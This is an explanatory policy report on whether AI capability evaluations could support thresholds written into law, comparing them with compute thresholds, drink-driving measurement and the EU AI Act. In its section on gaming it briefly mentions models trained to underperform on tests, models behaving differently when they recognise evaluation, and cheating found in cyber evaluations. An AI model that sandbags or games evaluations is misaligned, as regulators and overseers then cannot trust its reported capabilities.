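# When AI evaluations could support capability thresholds fixed in law

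## What a capability threshold in law would ask of a test

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies build these models to write, program, analyse data and operate other software. Much of this ability is dual-use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and might also help terrorists develop toxins.

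Two of the first laws to put duties on the developers of these models, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, use the amount of computation in training as a threshold. The EU act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). SB 53 covers developers who train with more than 10^26 operations and leaves those with revenue above $500 million a year to define dangerous capabilities themselves (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

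Neither law sets a test score at which a duty begins. A legislature could add one only if the tests were good enough to support a legal threshold, and a court would hold a test to a higher standard than a research group does.

The tests are evaluations, which are procedures for measuring what an AI model can do or tends to do. An evaluation includes the tasks, the test conditions and the scoring. Evaluations differ greatly in cost and in the strength of the evidence they give. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a range from automated question sets to studies in which novices attempt a task with and without the model's help. The question sets are quick but often give an incomplete picture. The studies with novices take much longer, and their results apply better outside the test.

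### Compute, capability and risk

A threshold is a value that triggers a duty or decision when it is exceeded, and AI policy uses three kinds. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have long used risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI version might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack costing more than a set amount.

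The public cares about risk, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. Training compute is much easier to measure. Anyone with the records can count the operations, often before training has finished, though the count is a very rough guide to danger. A model's capabilities are a better guide than compute and harder to measure. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as an initial filter to pick out models for scrutiny, and capability as the main trigger for extra safety measures. They consider risk the ideal basis for these decisions, but judge risk estimates too immature to decide anything alone.

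Under this scheme, risk still helps determine the capability threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps the routes by which a model could contribute to harm, and finally looks for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level depends on the model, how many people want to misuse it, what resources they have and how well society has prepared. A capability threshold fixed in a statute would continue to reflect how these factors were judged when the legislature voted, even if they later changed.

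### A legal limit that rests on a measurement

Drink-driving law shows what must accompany a numerical limit before courts will convict on it. In England and Wales the limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath. Legislators want to prevent impaired driving, and they use the limit as a proxy so that prosecutors need not prove impairment in each case. Driving while unfit through drink or drugs remains a separate offence, with no numerical limit.

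The Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance describes how drivers are tested for alcohol and drugs. At the roadside, police use a breath-testing device approved by a government minister, which indicates only whether the driver is likely to be over the limit. The evidential test comes later, usually at a police station. The driver gives two specimens of breath, and only the lower reading counts. Prosecutors do not charge drivers whose reading is below 40 micrograms, although the limit is 35. In cases involving drugs in the blood, an accredited laboratory analyses the specimen and allows for measurement error in the figure it reports. The suspect can ask for part of the same specimen to have it tested independently.

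The five-microgram margin dates from 1983 guidelines. Prosecutors adopted it partly to avoid constant disputes over the accuracy of tests in marginal cases, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Crown cuts drink drive margin of error as new limits come in*. Scotland has since cut its limit to 22 micrograms, and England and Wales may follow under a government road safety strategy, according to Cooke's *Drink-drive limit set to be slashed in England and Wales*. Legislators can change the limit because a microgram is the same quantity at 22 as at 35, on any approved machine and in any year.

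AI evaluation has no such unit. Perrier (2025) argues in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that the field has little metrology (the science of units, calibration and measurement error) and that its results mostly can't be compared. Nobody has shown that "capability" follows the well-established rules of measurement that length and temperature do. Testers have to infer it from performance on tasks, much as psychologists infer intelligence from test items.

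### Three things a law can do with a threshold

How reliable a test must be depends on what happens to a developer who crosses the line.

The use of a threshold with the mildest consequences is deciding which companies a law covers. A company covered by mistake has to file unnecessary reports, which is seldom worse than a nuisance. Convenience matters a lot at this stage. SB 53 directs a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, considering whether developers can know early that the law applies to them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Even an accurate capability score does badly on the first consideration, because there is no model to test before training.

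A threshold can also trigger extra duties for a developer whom the law already covers, such as tighter security, stronger safeguards against misuse, or an outside assessment. An error here can make the developer spend significant money on measures it doesn't need, or leave a dangerous model without safeguards. Such errors can often be corrected, though. If a score is close to the threshold, the regulator can order a more searching test before anything else happens. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers similarly treating closeness to a threshold as a reason for deeper evaluation. Koessler and colleagues have this use in mind when they call capability a key trigger.

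A legislature might reasonably accept an evaluation as grounds for further scrutiny years before accepting it as grounds for forbidding a model's release. A developer that could lose a product because of a score has every reason to contest each task, setting and line of scoring code. If the evaluation wrongly clears a model, the mistake may be impossible to undo, because a company that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot recall the copies. Similarly, in British law a positive roadside test can lead to an arrest, but a conviction needs better evidence.

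### What a court would need from the test

Above all, the test has to measure the ability the law describes. Suppose a statute covers helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and the test consists of multiple-choice questions about virology. A high score would show knowledge of virology, but it wouldn't show that this knowledge could get a novice through the laboratory work, and opposing counsel would challenge that inference. Measurement specialists call this property validity, and the Frontier Model Forum treats it as a key consideration for every method of assessment it describes.

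Different laboratories must also get the same result from the same model. Scores depend on the wording of the prompts, the tools the model can use, the number of attempts and the skill of the testers. Even competent teams can differ considerably in elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability. A model may also refuse a question it could have answered, so testers have to distinguish refusal from inability. The law would have to fix these testing conditions as well as the tasks, because otherwise the same model could fall above the threshold in one laboratory and below it in another.

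A test's rates of false negatives (models placed below a threshold they have crossed) and false positives (models placed above one they have not) both have to be on record. Without both rates, a legislature cannot choose a sensible margin, and a judge cannot tell a clear breach from a marginal one.

Gaming is harder to prevent in AI tests than in breath tests, because the model's developer often runs the test. Companies want high scores on a public leaderboard, but many would prefer low ones under a legal threshold, and they could get them by making little effort to elicit the model's capabilities or by training it to do badly on the relevant tasks. Koessler and colleagues raise a similar worry that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates of risk. A model can also act differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation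 awareness. The Forum expects that developers will increasingly have to deal with capabilities that undermine the assessments themselves.

Finally, someone must be able to repeat the test years later, since appeals are slow and a regulator will want to compare new models with old ones. For AI this means keeping the exact version of the model, along with the tools, the prompts, the scoring program and the tasks. Developers can train on the tasks if the regulator publishes them, but keeping them secret would prevent an accused company from checking the result independently, as a driver can with a share of the blood specimen. Giving accredited laboratories confidential access to the tasks might address both problems.

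Perrier thinks a shared theory and shared standards of measurement would help laboratories replicate each other's work and would let licensing thresholds rest on validated measures, as they do in other industries. His paper outlines a research programme, and he does not predict when the field will develop that theory and those standards.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is a set level of ability, such as completing a defined network attack without human help. A relative threshold compares a model with its contemporaries. The EU AI Act uses a relative threshold. *Article 3* defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* proposes applying this definition by combining scores on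 many existing benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing models) into a simple overall measure and identifying the models that score highest.

A relative threshold places fewer demands on the tests. If two models take the same test under the same conditions, a flaw that affects both equally has little effect on their ranking. The threshold also doesn't need redrafting as the technology improves. But ranking near the top doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, and a model that hasn't changed can drop out of the category just because its rivals have improved. An absolute threshold stays tied to a particular harm, so it needs a test whose score is meaningful without comparison to other models.

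A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. It is then of little use for a relative threshold, but it may still serve an absolute one. If every leading model scores 98% on a test, for example, the test can still show that each of them has passed a line at 50%.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

Ruling a capability in means showing that a model has it. One sound demonstration can be enough, such as the model carrying out an attack unaided on a fair test. Ruling a capability out means showing that the model lacks it, and failure on a test is much weaker evidence for that. A model that has the capability may still fail because it refuses the task, has poor tools, or is tested by people who miss a prompt that a determined criminal would later find.

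Developers already claim that their models lack dangerous capabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to support such claims, each of which relies on assumptions. A relative assessment shows that the new model is weaker than one the developer has already judged safe. This helps only if that judgement was right and the new model has not improved in some narrow, dangerous field. A bottleneck assessment shows that the model cannot supply a skill that experts think an attacker would lack, such as laboratory technique. It depends on the experts having picked the right obstacle. In a threat simulation, people attempt a substantial part of the attack in a harmless form, with and without the model. This requires fewer assumptions about obstacles, but the scenario must be realistic and there must be enough participants to detect a real effect.

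The proof a law requires depends on its wording. If duties begin when a model crosses a capability threshold, the regulator has to show that the model has the capability. If a developer must instead show that a model is below the threshold before releasing it, a test that was good enough for the regulator may fall well short, because the developer has to show that the capability is absent.

### How often a fair test gives the wrong answer

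Even a perfectly designed test will sometimes misclassify a model if it has a limited number of tasks. Suppose the legal threshold is 50% on a test of 100 independent tasks, and a model would succeed on 55% of such tasks if testers had an endless supply. The model's true success rate is above the threshold, but its score on any particular set of 100 tasks will vary around 55%, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. The threshold is therefore about one standard error below the true rate, so by the normal approximation the model would score below it, and be wrongly cleared, about 16% of the time.

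To cut that to 5%, the gap of 5 points must equal 1.645 standard errors, which takes 1.645² × 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.05², or about 270 tasks. Testing a model closer to the line takes many more tasks, about 1,700 if its true rate is 52%.

A margin like the one for drivers reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. If the regulator acted only on scores above 58%, a model with a true rate of exactly 50% would trigger the duty only about 5% of the time on a 100-task test, but the 55% model would be missed about 73% of the time. British prosecutors set their margin to benefit the driver. A legislature that feared a missed weapons capability more than an unnecessary safeguard might do the opposite and act on any score above 47%. The 55% model would then be missed about 5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 45% would trigger the duty about a third of the time.

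This arithmetic covers only sampling error. It assumes that the tasks measure the right thing, which adding more tasks of the same kind cannot establish. It also assumes that the tasks are independent. If fifty of them are variations on one problem, a model that can solve one will probably solve most of the others, and the test provides far less evidence than the same number of independent tasks would.

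## What researchers, evaluators and safety institutes have predicted

People who build and run AI evaluations often say that their tests aren't ready for decisions with serious consequences, but they seldom say when the tests will be ready. None of the statements below gives a year by which an evaluation could support a capability threshold written into law. A few date other predictions, such as whether companies will use outside testers. Most are undated judgements ("immature", "nascent"), and some compare AI testing with older fields, such as aviation, that took decades to develop reliable tests.

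### Forecasts with a date

In *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*, sandman (2025) asked users of Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events, whether any developer would skip an outside test of a new model's dangerous capabilities in 2029. By October 2025, the combined forecast of 49 users was a 60% chance that this would happen. The question closes on 1 January 2030.

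This forecast is about what companies will do, and it provides very little evidence about how reliable the tests will be. A developer could skip an outside evaluation in 2029 even if evaluations had become excellent, and every developer could commission one even if the results were still too unreliable for a court. The word "any" also means that one release by one company without an outside evaluation is enough for a yes. A 60% chance of that is compatible with outside testing being almost universal.

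Alongside sandman's question, Metaculus listed two about American politics. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that the United States would adopt a federal law, regulation or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, and a 10% chance that the government would have a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. A federal rule containing a capability threshold would almost certainly count as mandating safety checks, so 25% is roughly the highest chance these forecasters would have given such a rule by that date. They may have been thinking mainly about Congress and the White House. In September 2026 the leading American developers signed a document of voluntary safety steps with President Trump, a sign that there would be no government regulation for now, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

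The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, coordinates a network of similar institutes from nine countries and the European Union. In February 2026 it said in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that it would lead work on more detailed best-practice documents later that year. By July the network had finished its first guide, as AISI reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide advises outside evaluators on choosing a suitable benchmark, keeping results comparable, improving elicitation in repeated rounds and logging their tests. These practices would help a court that wanted a result repeated, but AISI gave no date by which tests would reach any particular standard of accuracy.

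### Judgements without a date

In a 2025 call for proposals, the research funder Open Philanthropy worried that evaluation "isn't mature enough" to support if-then commitments. In these, a developer agrees to take a set action, such as pausing training or improving security, if a model reaches a capability threshold. A threshold in law would work the same way, except that a legislature would write the condition and a regulator would enforce it.

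The foundation saw three problems: existing benchmarks couldn't provide strong evidence that a model was dangerous, researchers didn't understand how capabilities grow or relate to one another, and outside evaluators struggled to get access to models. It wanted tasks that would take world-class experts days or longer, so that a model's success would be compelling evidence that it could cause serious harm. It also asked for research on the lowest level of capability that would enable such harm, and on when a high score justifies action. A legislature would need answers to both questions before it could sensibly set a numerical threshold in law.

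Open Philanthropy expected its grants to run for six months to two years, at $200,000 to $5 million each. That implies findings by about 2027, though a funding period is not a forecast that the research will succeed. The foundation also cited the International AI Safety Report 2025, a government-backed evidence review that described an "evaluation gap" and warned that companies were deploying models faster than anyone could evaluate the risks.

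Developers had accepted much of this a year earlier. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* described the metrology of AI safety as "still relatively immature". In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined the documents in which developers set their own thresholds, mainly the first version of Anthropic's. Kasirzadeh found no rigorous justification for the specific quantitative thresholds, and called for ways to hold developers accountable when they assign a model too low a danger level. A legislature that copied one of these numbers into law would be relying on the same weak justification.

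*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reported priorities that a broad group of researchers could agree on. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the conference behind it, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British institute and the EU's AI Office. The paper called metrology "an important open area of research" and predicted that better measurement would reduce uncertainty and with it "the need for large safety margins".

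The contents list of Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has no section on metrology under risk assessment, where the first entry is now "System Evaluations". The 2025 edition had a separate metrology section. This change of headings is weak evidence that anyone has solved the measurement problem.

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, set the most demanding conditions in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025). They argue that AI evaluation needs two things to become a science: theories that produce testable hypotheses, and instruments whose results are consistent and hold outside the test. Researchers would then have to keep refining both. They contrast this with the current habit of building fixed benchmarks quickly and expecting them to be much less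 useful within a few months.

Much of the evaluation that Weidinger and colleagues want is unnecessary for a capability threshold. In their example of misinformation, testers can check a model's factual accuracy from its output alone, but they would have to study people to learn whether they believe a false answer, and study the platforms that carry it to learn how far it spreads. A law with a threshold based on whether a model could complete a defined network attack would require none of this. The paper is therefore stronger evidence against a law that requires a general finding of safety than against a threshold for one narrow skill.

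The same caution applies to an Anthropic paper of November 2026. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported Anthropic's argument that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves over a longer conversation. That is a problem for anyone testing safeguards, whereas testers measuring the most a model can do need to get past its refusals.

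Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR in September 2026 that nobody had worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. She thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex, because each step from a single model to a full system to a group of interacting agents adds sources of variation. If she is right, reliable tests are not necessarily getting closer each year. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it was very difficult to make results informative outside the test setting.

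### What the government institutes expect

The institutes are more positive about progress but more guarded about what it will lead to. In February 2026, UK AISI said the network's members agreed that evaluators should state a test's purpose before running it, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and estimate the uncertainty in their results. Members also agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but had not settled on how. The distinction between models and systems matters to a legislature because the same model can do more when a company connects it to tools and less when filters block its answers. In July, UK AISI said the network would next work on other shared problems, especially how to evaluate agentic capabilities, meaning a model's ability to carry out long tasks by itself.

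UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) comes closest to describing a route from testing to binding rules. AISI said that rapid progress in AI had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now arise earlier, while a model is still in development. It planned to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

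That plan doesn't specify a year for "later". Developers and institutes must agree on a practice before standards bodies can adopt it, and a legislature would normally want the standard before making it compulsory. AISI's point about development raises another difficulty for the law, because a test that a company runs just before release would come too late for a risk that arises inside the company months earlier.

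According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the British institute and its American counterpart do not use standardised methods. Some critics conclude that such tests cannot justify declaring a model safe or unsafe. The network's guide partly addresses this complaint, but it is not binding.

Many of those who call the field immature have a stake in that judgment. Open Philanthropy was inviting research proposals, the institutes' work is testing, and developers would bear the cost of any legal duty. Their agreement is still some evidence, because a company that wants to avoid regulation and a funder that worries about catastrophe are unlikely to exaggerate in the same direction for the same reason.

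### Apollo Research's three stages

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, described in January 2024 what a field must achieve before legislators can rely on it. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) divides the development of a field into three stages:

- **Nascent.** Researchers are still defining basic terms and trying out procedures, and they share few or no standards.
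- **Maturing.** Companies, auditors, academics and policymakers agree informally on good practice, but not firmly enough for comprehensive laws.
- **Mature, or "ready for law".** The field has formal standards, widely accepted techniques and statistical estimates of confidence, and the consequences of each result are well defined.

Apollo Research considered AI evaluation to be at an early stage, especially for dangerous capabilities. Tests for fairness and bias were further along, with years of practice and some voluntary standards. Apollo's main evidence was how much scores depend on the way testers phrase a question. One study it cited found that small changes in formatting could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had reported a change of about 5 points from writing answer options as "(1)" instead of "(A)", or from adding a space.

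Such changes can reverse a comparison between models. Google reported that its Gemini Ultra model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using a new method of combining many answers. With a simple majority vote over 32 answers from each model, GPT-4 scored higher. Days later Microsoft published another prompting technique that put GPT-4 narrowly ahead. A threshold set between the two models' scores would have applied to a different model depending on the testing method, even though neither model had changed.

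Apollo Research also listed questions that a mature field should be able to answer, including what exactly a test measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, whether repeated runs agree and how well today's results predict those of future systems. Another is whether testers can guarantee statistically that, for example, a bad outcome has a chance below 1 in 10,000 in normal use. Claiming that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials, far more than the 100 tasks in the test discussed earlier, assuming the trials are independent and none produces a bad outcome.

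Apollo Research dates the stages of development only for aviation. It compares nascent AI evaluation with aviation at the beginning of the twentieth century, when pioneers were trying to get aeroplanes to fly reliably. Aviation was maturing between about 1920 and 1950, a period that includes the American Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which Apollo dates to 1944. It became mature after about 1960, when safety standards began to draw on statistical analysis and regulators enforced more detailed rules.

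Aviation took about 40 years to go from the start of its maturing stage to maturity. If AI evaluation had begun to mature when Apollo published its post, the same pace would make it ready to support a reliable legal threshold in about 2064. Apollo does not make this calculation, and the history of one industry is too little evidence for such a forecast.

The institutes' agreement in February 2026 and their guide in July fit Apollo's description of a maturing field fairly well. AI evaluation reached this point less than three years after Apollo called it nascent, whereas aviation spent roughly 20 years in the nascent stage. However, the institutes agreed on general principles, and it is easier to agree that evaluators should report uncertainty than to agree on which test proves that a model can help someone make a weapon.

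### Whether law has to wait for a mature field

Apollo's own timeline includes the Air Commerce Act, which Congress passed in 1926, more than 30 years before the point at which Apollo considers aviation ready for law. Apollo partly allows for this, since it says only that a maturing field cannot support *comprehensive* laws. Still, the example suggests that legislators can act on a technology long before its tests are mature.

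Road safety developed in a similar way. According to Weidinger and colleagues, the car industry at first blamed drivers, and the response was driver education, licences and laws against drunk driving. Deaths kept rising, and attention moved to the design of the car and its "crashworthiness", or how well it protects people in a collision. In 1966 Congress passed a vehicle safety law that created a national agency. The meaning of crashworthiness kept changing, and in Europe it grew to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Ralph Nader, who had campaigned for the American law, attributed much of its success to the enforcement of compulsory standards.

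In this account the law helped to improve measurement by giving an agency the money and authority to test cars for decades and to refine the tests as it learned. In Apollo's scheme the research comes before the law. The two accounts conflict less once the type of law is specified, because an agency that can revise its standards may reasonably begin with rough ones, while a legislature that writes a single score into a statute needs a good test from the start.

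### What could make AI testing faster or slower to mature

AI testers have some advantages over the engineers of the 1920s. They can run software thousands of times without building anything or risking a pilot. Raconteur reported in January 2026 that UK AISI had made 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and carry out illicit tasks across 22 models. Automation is also reducing the work of reading results. UK AISI has released one tool that helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did during a long test, and another that stops a test once its estimates are precise enough.

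The statistical methods already exist too. Apollo Research suggests borrowing from physics, where researchers sometimes require a result to lie five standard deviations from what chance would produce. UK AISI has published a statistical method that accounts for an evaluation's structure, for instance when several tasks are variations on one problem. According to Apollo, aviation standards had no statistical backing until after 1960.

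More money would help, because evaluation has become expensive for academics. Researchers could run older language benchmarks on a laptop within a few hours. Weidinger and colleagues report that a single run of HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford University, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. But these sums are small for a government, and a well-funded regulator could repeat such tests often.

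Money and automation can speed up only some of the work. Studies with novices still take as long as the novices need. Scientific disagreement is a more basic limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems that persist because scientists disagree from those that persist because organisations have not implemented what everyone already accepts. A larger budget can fix poor record-keeping within a year or so. It can also pay for research into what "capability" means, but it can't guarantee an answer by a given date.

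The lack of a stable theory is probably the biggest reason to expect slow progress. Aircraft engineers can use physics to estimate how much load a wing will bear before anyone flies it. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate what a model will be able to do. Weidinger and colleagues use the example of the thermometer, whose history gives some hope that a field can begin without a finished theory. Early thermometers gave different readings, so their makers had to find liquids that behaved reliably, and scientists learned more about temperature itself by calibrating the instruments. Unlike temperature, however, AI models keep changing while researchers learn to measure them.

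The capabilities of leading AI models change over time. Open Philanthropy noted that leading models scored below 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when it was first released. By the time of the 2025 call, OpenAI was reporting 25% for its o3 model. Even a single model's capability is hard to measure. UK AISI found that letting AI agents use more computation during a test changed their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. It also found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability in 2026.

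In aviation, medicine and road safety, people could also check their tests against real harm, which AI regulators hope never to see. Engineers could compare their tests with real crashes. Weidinger and colleagues note that doctors' reports to an American database helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and led to a warning and adjusted dosing advice for the young males most affected. If a capability threshold is meant to prevent a biological attack that kills thousands, regulators can't check the test against past attacks with AI, because there have been none. Smaller cyberattacks are much more common and leave records, so legislators may be able to trust a threshold for hacking sooner than one for biological weapons, although none of these sources predicts this.

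| Who and when | Statement | Condition for progress | Has it come due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, January 2024 | Evaluation is nascent and not yet "ready for law" | Formal standards, accepted techniques, statistical confidence and defined consequences | No date given for AI |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Evaluation is not mature enough for if-then commitments | Harder tests, better science and access for outsiders | No date attached |
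| Song and colleagues, 2025 | Metrology is an open area of research | Precise and repeatable measurement | No date attached |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2025 | Evaluation must mature into a science | Real-world relevance, repeated refinement and strong institutions | No date attached |
| sandman's question on Metaculus, October 2025 | 60% chance of a frontier release in 2029 without outside evaluation | None; it concerns practice, not reliability | No, it closes on 1 January 2030 |
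| UK AISI, February 2026 | The network will write more detailed guidance in 2026 | Agreement among the institutes | Yes, the first guide was ready in July 2026 |
| Reuel, in NPR, September 2026 | Evaluations are getting less accurate as systems grow more complex | None stated | No date attached |
| UK AISI, October 2026 | Best practice could later inform formal standards | Cooperation with developers | No date attached |

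### What the missing date shows

AI researchers have made forecasts on other questions, but their answers can depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey cited by Open Philanthropy, the median answer from machine-learning experts was a 50% chance that AI could fully automate all *tasks* by 2048. For a similar question about all *occupations*, the median date was 2120, 72 years later. A survey that asked when evaluations will be "reliable enough for law" would probably be at least as sensitive to wording, because the answer depends on how the law would use the result.

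The institutes have a further reason to say little about dates. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, said its job is to "cut through speculation with rigorous science" in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. An official who named a year would also be making a political statement, since ministers could cite a distant date to delay legislation and campaigners could cite a near one to demand it.

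The lack of a predicted date is not evidence that reliable thresholds are either close or decades away. It also doesn't show that experts think such thresholds are impossible, a view with its own arguments. Most of these statements come from people describing the state of their field, not from surveys of forecasters, and someone may have published a dated prediction elsewhere.

A forecast would need a narrower question. For example, by the end of 2028, will two accredited laboratories that separately test the same ten models against a published threshold for cyberattacks place at least nine of them on the same side of it? Forecasters could give that a probability, and anyone could check the answer in January 2029. The answer would show only whether the laboratories agreed, not whether the test was valid.

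## The case for keeping training compute as the trigger, as in the EU AI Act

A legislature that wants to act before anyone has shown that capability tests are reliable needs another trigger. The EU chose training compute. Defenders of that choice would keep compute as the trigger while evaluations improve, and use evaluations mainly to decide what a developer must do once the law covers its model.

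### How the Act classifies a model

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk". Under Article 51(1), a model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, as evaluated with suitable methods, "including indicators and benchmarks", or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

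The EU AI Act's legal test is already a capability test. The compute threshold of 10^25 operations appears only in Article 51(2), as a rebuttable presumption that a model meets that test. Compute substitutes for a measurement that the Act calls for but doesn't specify.

*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. The guidelines are not binding, but they describe how the Commission will enforce the Act. Developers should be able to make this estimate because they have to reserve the computers in advance.

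When it notifies the Commission, a developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, for example because the model isn't among the most advanced. Its evidence should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The burden of proof is on the developer, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Its duties continue while the Commission decides and end if the Commission accepts the arguments, though the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

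This arrangement works fairly well even with poor tests, because an unclear benchmark result leaves the presumption in place. The Commission therefore doesn't need an accurate test to keep a model in the category. To rebut the presumption, the developer only has to show that its model is behind its rivals, which is easier than measuring how dangerous the model is. Benchmark scores already have a legal use in Europe, although no score triggers a duty.

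Lawyers can still disagree about what the developer has to disprove. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model should fall into the category only if it has high-impact capabilities and also poses systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. Otherwise a model with near-perfect guardrails would be included just for being among the most advanced. The European Commission treats safeguards as part of how a covered developer meets its duties, not as a reason for exemption. Its reading keeps classification closer to what evaluations can measure, because testers can observe what a model does more directly than they can estimate its chance of causing harm.

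For the second route, Annex XIII lists seven criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*:

- the number of parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training, or related measures such as cost and energy
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
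- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

The annex sets no passing score and assigns no weights to its criteria. The Commission could therefore designate a model below 10^25 FLOP largely because of its test results, but a developer couldn't predict whether this would happen. After six months, a designated developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

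Until the Commission adopts further criteria, its guidelines treat only compute as a trigger for notification, through either the 10^25 threshold or a separate one for modified models. A model that reached the frontier with less compute would meet the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, but its developer would not have to report it. The Commission would have to learn about the model some other way and then designate it.

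### Why defenders prefer to count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve a regulator's attention. They rely on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute tend to have lower prediction error. Models with lower error tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it, and more people are likely to depend on it.

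Compute has practical advantages besides being easy to count. Cloud providers can help check a developer's compute figure without seeing the model's design. Developers can't easily evade the threshold, since cutting compute usually makes the model worse. Large training runs are also expensive, so the rules mostly apply to companies that can afford to comply.

Training compute is simple to calculate. Heim and Koessler use the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip used for AI training. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, such as 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

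Small errors in measuring training compute matter little. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so a 20% error equals about seven weeks of growth. That is much less serious than an error that permanently puts a model on the wrong side of a capability threshold.

Heim and Koessler want training compute to play only a limited role. They think regulators should use it to learn which models exist and to make developers investigate the risks. It can also trigger precautionary safeguards, as long as developers may later remove those that prove unnecessary. The safeguards finally required should depend on other measures, such as capability thresholds. Heim and Koessler consider capability evaluations too hard to carry out early enough to serve as a first filter, "at least currently".

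*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, similarly recommends using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because improvements in algorithms make it increasingly difficult to track a fixed level of ability with compute. This gives the threshold a clearer purpose, and a regulator could check whether it was working by counting the models above it.

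The agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because Heim co-wrote both and Koessler also co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds that makes the same recommendation. The practical arguments are easy to check independently, though, and the European Commission has accepted some of them. For a lower threshold of 10^23, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, it calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable approach "at present".

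In the Commission's examples for that lower threshold, capability overrides compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only play chess is not general-purpose, even though its compute is well above the threshold. A model below the threshold can count as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. According to a footnote, the Commission may take benchmarks into account in future.

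### What the count leaves out

Heim and Koessler concede that a compute threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They think other laws can partly deal with the dangerous models it misses, for example by regulating specialised models that need little compute. Regulating specialised models wouldn't help with a general-purpose model that became dangerous because its developer had found a better way to train it.

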